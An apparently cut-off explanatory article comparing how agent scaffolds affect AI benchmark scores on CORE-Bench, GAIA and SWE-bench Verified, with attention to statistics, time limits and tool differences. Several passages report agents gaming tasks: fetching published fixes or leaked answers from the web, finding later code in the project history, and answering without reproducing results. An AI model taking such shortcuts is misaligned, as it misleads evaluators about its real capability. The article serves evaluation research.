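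Repeating the comparison matters more as tasks get longer. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. Stronger models need longer tasks, which are more likely to fill the context window. Fan and colleagues found that a scaffold's handling of context matters most when the window fills. Claude Code's compaction and subagents could therefore help more on longer tasks than they did in February.

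## CORE-Bench under four scaffolds

METR found no clear difference between Claude Code and a simple loop for Claude Opus 4.5. Two months earlier, in December 2025, Princeton researchers had reported that the same model nearly doubled its score on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, when it ran in Claude Code instead of their own scaffold. In June 2026 they published a larger comparison of three models and four scaffolds, and used the logs to look for the cause.

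### Rerunning a paper's code

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can repeat the computations behind a published study. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built it from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, and kept 45 for testing. Each paper comes with a capsule, a package of code and data from the website CodeOcean.

At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no recipe for recreating the original software environment. It has to install the necessary packages, find and run the correct script, and answer questions about the output. A question might ask for a neural network's test accuracy after epoch 10, or a correlation shown in a plot. The agent passes a task only if all its answers are right. Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times, and the scorer accepts numbers within a 95% prediction interval around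 their results.

Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Agent by spending a few days adapting AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, to the CORE-Bench tasks. They added hints about common mistakes, such as a reminder to install all dependencies before running the code, and an automatic check that the answer file had the right fields. These changes raised GPT-4o's score on CORE-Bench Hard from 6.7% to 21.5% and GPT-4o-mini's from 2.2% to 16.3%. Siegel and colleagues expected stronger models to need less of this help.

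*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises the benchmark for being biased towards papers that are already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues chose such papers deliberately, because checking a paper from scratch can take hours. The bias is a serious problem for estimating how agents would do on a typical paper, but it matters less for comparing scaffolds, since all of them get the same tasks.

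### One scaffold for every model

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton, was an attempt to compare models under equal conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000. For CORE-Bench Hard, the team ran every model in a version of CORE-Agent built on smolagents, a Hugging Face library that makes it easy to switch models.

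The team also tested a second scaffold on some benchmarks. CORE-Agent beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, and the specialised SWE-agent beat the general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Most pairings were too expensive to rerun, so any single gap could be partly due to chance.

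Kapoor and colleagues also report a ninefold difference in cost between SeeAct and Browser-Use at similar accuracy. SeeAct ran GPT-5 and Browser-Use ran Claude Sonnet 4, so the model differed as well as the scaffold.

### Opus 4.5 in Claude Code

Soon after the team published a CORE-Agent score for Opus 4.5, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, sent them a much better result from Claude Code. The team checked it over three days and announced it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table combines results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* and *CORE-Agent*.

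| Tasks solved (%), one run each | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent, high reasoning | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 77.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 44.4 | 62.2 |
| Sonnet 4 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

The announcement says that, by contrast, Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. That is true of its better CORE-Agent run, but its high-reasoning CORE-Agent run matched its Claude Code score. The gap in the better run is four of 45 tasks, so it is weak evidence that Opus 4.1 does better with CORE-Agent.

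The evidence for an interaction between model and scaffold is stronger. Even if we assume that Opus 4.1 gained nothing from Claude Code, Opus 4.5 gained 36 points more. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 14 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The team then checked the remaining failures by hand and found faults in nine tasks. In some, the scorer had rejected answers over tiny rounding differences. In others, the question was ambiguous, and one task needed a dataset that was no longer online. After corrections, the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. The leaderboard gives a corrected score only for this run, so 78% is the fair figure to compare with CORE-Agent's 42%.

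The team had assumed that models and scaffolds were loosely coupled, so one scaffold could work for all models. It now doubted this and considered choosing scaffolds for particular models. It also asked AI companies to disclose the scaffold behind every published score, and warned that companies that can train a model for their own scaffold have an advantage over outside developers.

The announcement suggests two possible causes. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed hints may have begun to hinder stronger models. If either were the full explanation, the next Opus model should also have struggled in CORE-Agent, but it scored 100% there on the corrected benchmark.

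The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has since paused updates with new models, and the team now concentrates on measuring reliability.

### Three models on the corrected benchmark

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of strong agents and found 15 tasks with errors. In 20 tasks, some of which also had errors, an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything, for example by counting rows in a file that already existed. They removed 16 tasks, corrected others and added 10. CORE-Bench v1.1 has 39 tasks, so each is worth 2.6 percentage points.

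Each of three models ran in CORE-Agent, OpenCode and its maker's scaffold (Claude Code or Codex). The table gives the reasoning setting in brackets.

| Tasks solved (%) | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Vendor scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1 (none) | 82.1 (thinking) | 89.7 (thinking) |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 (none) | 82.1 (none) | 92.3 (adaptive) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 (medium) | 84.6 (high) | 94.9 (medium), 97.4 (high) |

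CORE-Agent produced both the best and the worst score in the table. With this scaffold, Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 20, a gap of 49 percentage points. In Codex, with the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 37. GPT-5.4 solved one more task than Opus 4.6 when both ran in OpenCode, and also when each ran in its vendor's scaffold with GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning.

Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent on the old benchmark, which surprised the team in December, but only 8 points (three tasks) higher on the new one. The changes to tasks and scoring may explain much of the smaller gap, and the two sets of runs may also have used different settings. Either way, the near-doubling on the old benchmark is a poor guide to how much Claude Code helps Opus 4.5 in general.

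The different reasoning settings make some comparisons in the table unreliable, but four pairs match:

- Opus 4.5 with thinking scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in OpenCode.
- Opus 4.6 without reasoning scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 82.1% in OpenCode.
- GPT-5.4 at medium scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent.
- GPT-5.4 at high scored 97.4% in Codex and 84.6% in OpenCode.

Reasoning effort also made little difference to GPT-5.4 within Codex, where its score ranged from 92.3% at the lowest setting to 97.4% at the highest.

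Time limits are a bigger concern. CORE-Agent had five hours per task and one retry, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes and three retries. Some papers in the benchmark have code that can take almost 45 minutes to run, not counting package installation. Timeouts caused five of Claude Code's seven failures and nine of OpenCode's 20. In one timeout, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had already computed the right value. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent's three-task lead over Claude Code could therefore come entirely from its longer time limit. A short time limit can't explain GPT-5.4's low score, since it did worst in CORE-Agent, which gave it the most time.

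### Figures, fixes and rewrites

To find out how the scaffolds changed the models' behaviour, Nadgir and colleagues had a language model classify all 390 logs from these pairings. One difference was where the agents got their answers. Many results appear both in a plot and as numbers in the program's text output, so an agent can use either.

| Model | Answers read from a figure in CORE-Agent | Answers read from a figure in the vendor scaffold | Score in CORE-Agent |
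|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 62% | 3% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31% | 3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 1% | 51.3% |

One task asks for a result about people sharing political news. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 computed the group averages in R and never opened the plot. In CORE-Agent, it sent the plot to a vision model, which named the wrong group. Opus 4.6 caught the mistake only because it also calculated the answer itself.

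Some models read figures poorly. In 2024, GPT-4o in CORE-Agent answered 88% of text questions correctly but only 59% of figure questions, even when it was given the finished output. But the table provides little evidence that figures alone explain the low scores, since Opus 4.5 used figures more often than GPT-5.4 and scored far higher.

Accuracy depended more on what happened before the agent looked at the figure. Answers read from figures were right 93% of the time after a clean run of the original code, but only 47% of the time when the agent had abandoned that code and turned to a figure as a fallback.

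Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's deficit to such failed fallbacks, but their own classification of failures fits this only loosely. They classify 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures as computing or choosing the wrong quantity, and five as falling back on a figure or the web. Some of the 14 may also have begun with a fallback, but the categories don't show this.

The other main difference was how agents **repaired code**. When a paper's code crashes, an agent can look for the cause and change as little as possible, or it can write its own version of the analysis. In one task, a PyTorch program crashed because a folder's path was too long. GPT-5.4 in Codex found the cause, changed one setting and ran the original program successfully. In another, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code couldn't install an R package, so it wrote its own analysis, prepared the data differently and got the wrong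 answer.

Runs with a targeted fix succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for rewrites. The gap was almost the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, so it isn't only because agents choose rewrites for harder papers. Codex used targeted fixes in 82% of its runs and CORE-Agent in 49%.

This probably explains some, but not all, of CORE-Agent's deficit. Over all their runs, Codex solved 96% of tasks and CORE-Agent 78%, a gap of 18 points. If CORE-Agent had used targeted fixes as often as Codex, and every extra fix had replaced a rewrite, its score would have risen by 0.33 × 27.4, or about 9 points, at the success rates above. That is half the gap.

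Even that estimate assumes that the choice of strategy caused the success. An agent may well rewrite the code because several fixes have already failed, in which case the rewrite is as much a sign of trouble as a cause of it. The choice of papers also favours fixes, because the researchers had confirmed that the original code could run. If a paper's code can't be repaired, a rewrite might be the only way to get an answer.

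### The same score from different tasks

Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It failed seven tasks in each scaffold, but only one task in both. Nadgir and colleagues take this as evidence that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve.

Two runs in the same scaffold could also produce different results. If Opus 4.5 had an 82.1% chance of solving every task on every attempt, two identical runs would differ on about 11.5 of the 39 tasks on average (2 × 0.821 × 0.179 × 39). Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true number would probably be lower. Nadgir and colleagues reran only GPT models in Codex, so there is no rerun baseline for Opus 4.5 in either scaffold. Reruns in other studies do change some outcomes.

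The same problem affects their finding that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each reach 100% if someone could pick the best scaffold for each task. Picking the best of three attempts raises a score even when all three use the same scaffold.

Chance is a much worse explanation for GPT-5.4's results. At medium reasoning, Codex solved 17 tasks that CORE-Agent failed, and CORE-Agent solved none that Codex failed. Random variation would have favored each scaffold on some tasks, as it may have done with Opus 4.5.

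### Broken links and early stops

The 17 tasks show that something about the CORE-Agent runs hurt GPT-5.4's performance, but the cause may not have been CORE-Agent's design. In the PyTorch task, the data folder contained links to a directory that didn't exist, so the model had no data. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Its failure on a heart-imaging study also began with broken links.

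These broken links are a fault in the set-up, much like OpenClaw's bare adapter. Repairing them would not change CORE-Agent's prompts, tools or loop. But the fault didn't affect both models equally. Opus 4.6 ran into broken links in the same PyTorch task, recreated them and passed.

If GPT-5.4 had passed both affected tasks, its score would have been 56%, still far below its score in Codex. The study's failure categories don't include set-up faults, so there may have been other such faults.

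The heart-imaging run also points to a problem in CORE-Agent itself. It ended after eight messages, before the R analysis had started, and Nadgir and colleagues blame CORE-Agent's output format. GPT-5.4's runs in CORE-Agent were generally short, averaging about 36 messages whether they passed or failed. The tasks it failed there but solved in Codex took an average of 75 messages in Codex. CORE-Agent allowed up to 200 steps, so that limit is unlikely to have ended the short runs.

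A stopping rule that stops one company's models too soon is part of the scaffold, although the scaffold's developers might be able to fix it quickly. OpenAI's reasoning models may have had similar trouble in CORE-Agent before. On the old benchmark, GPT-5 scored 26.7% in CORE-Agent and the older GPT-4.1 scored 33.3%, though the difference is only three tasks and could be chance. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged in 2025 that their agents used OpenAI's older API instead of the recommended one. If CORE-Agent still used the older API in 2026, that may also have lowered GPT-5.4's score.

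With GPT-5.1, Codex version 0.122 scored about 40% higher than the later version 0.130.0, which ran about two-thirds as many commands. Nadgir and colleagues used the older version for the accuracy results, in which GPT-5.1 scored 87.2%. The newer version would therefore have scored about 62% if the 40% is a relative difference, or 47% if it is in percentage points. They reran four other GPT models with the newer version, and the average pass rate across all the reruns, including GPT-5.1 with the older version, was 93%. The update therefore seems to have hurt GPT-5.1 in particular.

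## A pre-registered comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA

In the CORE-Bench comparison, time limits and some reasoning settings changed along with the scaffold. Jason Starace tried to change only the scaffold in a study published in June 2026. Starace pre-registered the study, publicly filing the predictions and planned analyses before collecting the results. Every run used Inspect.

The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that are simple for people but require an AI assistant to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In one example from Inspect Evals' *GAIA*, the assistant must find which word in a figure from a 2022 paper on AI regulation also describes a type of society in a 2016 article. Starace used the public questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from Level 2.

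The plan was to run five models (Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) three times on each of 139 questions in each of three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 runs. Of these, 5,907 completed. All 348 incomplete runs used Claude models.

### The scaffolds and the predictions

The ReAct scaffold was the unmodified default for GAIA in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made benchmarks. According to Inspect Evals, the default is `basic_agent()` with shell, Python and web-browsing tools, limited to one submission and 100 messages.

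In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner writes a short plan, an actor uses tools to find an answer, and a rater decides whether the answer is good enough. If it isn't, the planner revises the plan. Starace describes this as similar to METR's Triframe, though Triframe rates possible actions before running one instead of judging a finished answer.

Planner-Executor is simpler. A planner without tools writes one detailed plan, and an executor follows it.

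| Registered prediction | Starace's verdict |
|---|---|
| At Level 1, scaffolds differ by at least 10 points for at least one model | Supported |
| More capable models depend less on the scaffold | Rejected |
| Planner-Actor-Rater beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1 | Supported only for Claude models |
| Planner-Executor has an advantage on questions that come with a document | Rejected |

### Gaps between the best and worst scaffold

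A software fault ended 314 of the Claude runs early. Starace's main analysis counts them as wrong answers, and a second analysis leaves them out.

| Best minus worst scaffold (points) | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, faulty runs removed | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
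| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The study's headline result is a 28-point gap for Opus at Level 2, where it scored 83.7% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 55.8% with ReAct. With all runs included, that gap falls to 14 points, and the largest gap is Haiku's 23 points at Level 1.

The smallest gaps between the best and worst scaffolds may be pure chance. A gap measured this way can't be negative, so chance alone makes it positive on average, even when the scaffolds are equally good. For Gemini at Level 1, the difference between any two scaffolds has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so three equally good scaffolds would show an average gap of about 5.5 points. The measured gap was 5.7. GPT-5.5's gap at Level 1 is also about what chance would produce.

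Haiku's gap at Level 1 is much too large for that. It scored 45.9% in both ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater but 22.6% in Planner-Executor, so the first prediction holds.

The test of the prediction about documents was weak because only 16 questions came with a document. For each model and level, Starace compared Planner-Executor's lead over ReAct on these questions with its lead on the rest. One of the ten comparisons supported the prediction, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. The supporting result, for Opus at Level 1, disappeared without the faulty runs. But Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered every Level 2 document question correctly with ReAct, so Planner-Executor could improve their scores only on the other questions. This made the prediction look wrong whether or not planning helps with documents.

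### Testing whether models respond differently

To test for an interaction between model and scaffold, Starace fitted two statistical models to the results. With *p* as the chance of a correct answer, the simpler one is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = scaffold + model + level + question

In the first version, a change of scaffold multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor. The second version adds interaction terms between scaffold and model, so the factor can differ between models. With three scaffolds and five models, there are (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 such terms.

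Extra terms always improve the fit a little. If there were no interaction, the test statistic (twice the gain in log-likelihood) would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. The statistic was 83 with all runs and 122 without the faulty ones.

The test probably overstates the evidence, because it treats a model's three attempts at a question as independent after adjusting for the question's difficulty. Even if the three attempts always gave the same result, 83 would shrink only to about 28, which is still well above 15.5, so the interaction looks real.

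Which models gain most is less certain. Without the faulty runs, Planner-Actor-Rater multiplied the odds of success relative to ReAct by 3.3 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. With all runs included, the factors were 1.5 and 1.2, and the difference between the two models was no longer significant.

### Different tools in the baseline

The ReAct agent had a web browser that it operated step by step. The other two scaffolds had a text editor and `web_search()`, which used the model provider's search. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges. ReAct also had the 100-message limit, which Inspect Evals applies only to its default agent. Haiku averaged 30 tool calls per run in ReAct at Level 2, or about 60 messages, so some longer runs may have hit that limit.

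Planner-Actor-Rater and Planner-Executor had the same tools, so the comparison between them is much cleaner.

| Planner-Actor-Rater minus Planner-Executor (points) | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, faulty runs removed | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +23.3 | +25.0 | +20.2 | +26.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +2.3 | +3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | +5.7 | −2.9 | +4.3 | +1.3 |
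| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.3 | −1.3 | −10.9 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −4.3 | −4.3 |

Only Haiku's differences and Gemini's at Level 2 are statistically distinguishable from zero. They point in opposite directions, which is the best evidence in the study that the right scaffold depends on the model. Faulty runs don't explain this opposition. Gemini had none, and Haiku would still have done 12 points better in Planner-Actor-Rater even if every faulty Haiku run at Level 2 had been right in Planner-Executor and wrong in Planner-Actor-Rater.

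Planner-Actor-Rater and Planner-Executor work quite differently, yet without the faulty runs, Opus's scores in the two were within 1.3 points of each other, and both were about 27 points higher than its ReAct score. This is what we would expect if most of the 28-point gap for Opus came from the search tool. The gap could also come from planning, which both scaffolds include, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

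Starace's rejection of the second prediction also depends on the ReAct runs. Without the faulty runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds at Level 2 was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so the strongest Claude model was no less sensitive to the scaffold than the weakest. But when the tools are the same, Haiku is very sensitive at both levels, while Sonnet and Opus are hardly sensitive at all. That fits the prediction, but the scores of Gemini, a much stronger model than Haiku, still differed by 11 points at Level 2, so the prediction is better described as unresolved.

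The same problem affects the finding that Planner-Actor-Rater helps Claude models more than the others. With all runs included, its lead over ReAct at Level 2 was 14 points for Opus, 11 for Haiku and 10 for Sonnet, though Sonnet's was not quite significant. It was 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, neither close to significant. Claude may benefit more from a planner and a rater, or Anthropic's search may be a bigger improvement on the browser.

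Starace also reports that ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per run at Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two scaffolds. This difference may also be due to the tools, since opening a page, scrolling and following a link each take a call in a browser, while a provider's search can return an answer in one.

At Level 2, ReAct recovered from tool errors least often of the three scaffolds. Its recovery rate in runs with an error, averaged across models, was 38%, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater. The Planner-Actor-Rater average includes a 100% rate for Haiku, which had only one run with an error and recovered in it. Without that run, the average falls to about 43%.

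### A fault in Anthropic's web tool

The search tool also exposed the Claude runs to the fault. In long conversations, Inspect's compaction sometimes removed earlier results that contained a web address. If Claude then tried to open that address, Anthropic's page-fetching tool rejected it because it was no longer in the conversation, and returned an error code that Anthropic's Python library didn't recognise. The malformed result went back to Anthropic with the next request, which failed and ended the run.

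Starace patched the library before the third round of attempts. The patch stopped the original crash, but many runs still ended after the same error. The first round had 5 faulty runs, the second 67 and the third 242. None were ReAct runs, which didn't use the tool.

For Opus at Level 2, the fault affected 43 of 258 runs in Planner-Actor-Rater. Counting them all as wrong makes the score too low, since some would have succeeded. Excluding them, as Starace does to get the corrected scores, probably makes it too high, because the fault tended to affect long runs, which are more likely to involve hard questions. If half of the 43 had succeeded, Opus would have scored about 22 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct.

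A third analysis keeps only the questions that every pairing of model and scaffold completed, and the Opus gap there is 13.7 points. This doesn't confirm the lower figure, because the analysis still includes all three attempts at each of the 80 remaining Level 2 questions, including faulty attempts.

The first round is a better check because only 5 of its 834 Claude runs outside ReAct were faulty, and none of those 5 used Opus. Starace released the logs, so anyone can recalculate the gap from first attempts alone. That estimate would be noisier, with one attempt per question instead of three, and the difference in tools would remain.

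### Reasoning and a patched search tool

Contrary to the registered plan, Starace turned reasoning off for every model. UK AISI says Inspect can do this for Opus 4.7, but it may not have worked for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3 models use the high reasoning level unless the developer chooses another, and 3.1 Pro doesn't support the minimal level.

The token counts suggest that Gemini did reason. Its reported total exceeded the sum of the recorded categories by roughly 4,000 to 7,000 tokens per run. Starace attributes this excess to Google's search tool, but ReAct didn't have that tool and its excess was still more than 5,000 tokens. Hidden reasoning is a more likely explanation, because Inspect didn't include Gemini's reasoning in its output counts until July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog.

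If so, the study can't fairly compare Gemini with Claude. Comparisons between scaffolds for the same model are still valid, as long as the setting stayed the same. But the Claude results may not apply to Claude with reasoning on, because a separate planner probably helps a model more when it can't reason privately first.

Gemini's costs would also be too low. Planner-Executor with Gemini was the cheapest pairing at Level 2, at $0.23 per correct answer compared with $0.29 for GPT-5.5 in the same scaffold. Starace calculated these costs from the logged tokens, so counting several thousand more tokens per run could erase that difference.

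Starace had to patch Inspect separately for Gemini. Version 0.3.217, which Starace used, raised an error when Gemini's built-in search was combined with other tools, although Google had lifted that restriction in March. Starace removed the check, added the setting that Google required, and tested the change on one question. Upgrading Inspect would overwrite the patch.

Starace says that version 0.3.219 still lacked this feature, but the UK AI Security Institute's changelog lists it in 0.3.218, released on 6 May 2026. The patch affects only Gemini's runs with built-in search. It shouldn't distort the comparison between Planner-Actor-Rater and Planner-Executor, since both used the patch and every Gemini run completed. But anyone repeating the study with an unpatched copy of 0.3.217 would get errors instead of scores on those runs.

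### What the registration and logs made visible

Because Starace had registered the predictions, readers can tell which results the study set out to test. The first prediction concerned only Level 1, but the 28-point gap is at Level 2 and comes from an exclusion that Starace added after the fault appeared. The gap may still be informative, but without the registration a reader might have taken it for a planned test. Starace also had to report the predictions that failed, including one that the study could hardly test.

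Pre-registration can also specify how to count repeated attempts. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) tested a commercial agent called Leni on all 165 public GAIA questions. Leni scored 75.2% under a rule chosen in advance, which counted only the last completed attempt in the final set of runs. Counting a question as solved if any run had solved it would have raised the score to 83.0%.

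But registering a plan doesn't ensure that the scaffolds have the same tools. Starace's detailed appendices show the difference in tools, the faulty runs in each round, and Gemini's unexplained tokens, none of which readers could have seen from accuracy alone.

Agents could look up GAIA's public answers online, as some did in Liu and Han's early runs. Starace discusses the possibility that models had memorised answers, but looking them up could affect some scaffolds more than others. If a provider's search found pages with leaked answers more easily than the browser did, it would raise scores in Planner-Actor-Rater and Planner-Executor but not in ReAct. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* describes a search of every stored run for addresses known to contain leaked answers. A similar search of Starace's logs could help detect lookups, although a provider's search may not record every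 page it reads.

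## Three coding scaffolds measured against reruns

Few of the comparisons so far included an unchanged rerun, so it is hard to tell how much of each difference came from the scaffold rather than chance. In autumn 2026, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Swapping the scaffold usually changed the results about as much as a rerun did.

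Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. Eight of its 500 tasks need a public website for scoring, so Liu and Han dropped them and divided the other 492 into two sets. The hard set has the 45 tasks that annotators rated as taking more than an hour. The larger set has the remaining 447, of which 445 could be scored. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four also attempted the larger one.

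mini-SWE-agent gives the model only bash and never shortens the history. Claude Code and OpenCode add file tools, long system prompts and compaction. Liu and Han gave all three a limit of 300 steps and left most other settings as the developers had shipped them.

### Cutting off the network

In the early runs with web access, 71% of DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix, compared with only 4 of 445 attempts by Claude models. Attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Web access would therefore have helped some models far more than others, and it could also have favoured whichever scaffold had the best web tools. Liu and Han stopped relying on the prompt to keep agents offline and instead blocked all network access except to the model and a local store of software packages.

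An agent can find a fix this way without unusual settings. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) traces a run of Claude Code with its default web tools on. The agent's first four tool calls were web fetches. The fourth retrieved the official patch, and the agent cited the patch's URL in its final report.

Benchmarks differ in how strictly they prevent this. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking a list of GitHub addresses, so agents can still reach any copies on other sites. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) allows a connection only to the model. Neither measure is enough if the fix is already in the sandbox. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites reports of agents finding later versions of the code in the project's history, which the Center for AI Safety therefore also hides.

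Cutting off the network can also put one scaffold at a disadvantage. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails offline, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode solved five fewer hard tasks with one Qwen model, though a drop of that size could be chance.

### No scaffold led on every model

The table gives the number of hard tasks solved in each run.

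| Hard tasks solved (of 45) | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 10 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43) and 20 | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 and 23 | 22 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22 and 19 | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 and 23 | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 |
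| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37 and 36 | 37 | 38 |

Each scaffold scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the highest score with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scaffolds' averages across all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three scaffolds solved 24 tasks each in the second.

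On the larger set, even a statistically significant lead lost its significance when Liu and Han combined two runs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was significant after correction for multiple tests. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ran twice in each scaffold on two benchmarks outside programming. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the results ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the other.

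### Tasks that change outcome

Liu and Han count a task as flipped if an agent solves it in one run and fails it in another. On the hard set, the median rerun flipped 13% of tasks, or about six of the 45. Swapping the scaffold also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%.

Scores vary less than this because gains and losses largely cancel out. *SWE-agent* (2024) found the same thing with GPT-4. Its six runs scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but together they solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

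Equal flip rates don't prove that two scaffolds are equally good. Six flips could be three gains and three losses, or six losses. Liu and Han therefore checked whether each scaffold kept outperforming the other on the same tasks. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which only one scaffold of a pair solved the task in each run. The same scaffold solved it both times in five cases and the successful scaffold changed in seven, which is about the split that chance would produce.

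On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 had the same total score in two scaffolds but different outcomes on 12 of 39 tasks, or 31%. That is more than twice the typical rate for a rerun here, so the scaffold may have mattered more on CORE-Bench. But the tasks and time limits were different, and only a rerun on CORE-Bench could show whether it did.

### When a small difference means something

Liu and Han used McNemar's exact test to compare two single runs. It uses only the tasks on which the runs had different outcomes and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be by chance. If six tasks differ and all six favour the same scaffold, the two-sided probability is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With five tasks it is 6.3%, so at least six must differ for a significant result. *SudoBench* (2026), which also compares agents on 45 paired scenarios, gives the same minimum.

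Two runs on the hard set typically differ on only about six tasks, so the test will miss many real differences. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) explains that researchers often wrongly conclude that an effect is absent because a test was not significant. Showing that an effect is small requires the margin test, which Liu and Han applied with 90% intervals and METR's comparison lacked.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Claude Code trailed mini-SWE-agent by 7.8 points on the hard set (95% interval −16.7 to +1.1) and by 1.8 points on the larger set (90% interval −4.7 to +1.1). Neither difference was significant, but the interval for the hard set included a deficit of 15 points, while the interval for the larger set excluded any deficit of more than 5.

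The larger set allowed twelve such comparisons, three pairs of scaffolds for each of four models. In eight, the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode with a Qwen model. Five points is a fairly generous margin, and only two of the twelve intervals lay within 3 points of zero. Lakens recommends fixing the margin beforehand, but Liu and Han tightened theirs from 10 points to 5 after the larger set had run. This is less worrying than loosening it would have been, because the tighter margin made their claim harder to support.

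Averaged over the four models, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is strong evidence that the two were nearly equal on average for these models. But Claude Code trailed slightly with the Qwen models and led slightly with DeepSeek and Opus, and a test of whether the gap varied by model fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). A fifth model could well show a larger gap.

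In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found similarly small average differences but couldn't draw the same conclusion. On 80 private tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The 95% interval for the Opus difference ran from −10.0 to +7.5, so Arjmandi says the results don't establish equivalence. Opus scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold on repository tasks but 24 points higher on contest problems, although Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data.

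### OpenCode's deficit and its lead

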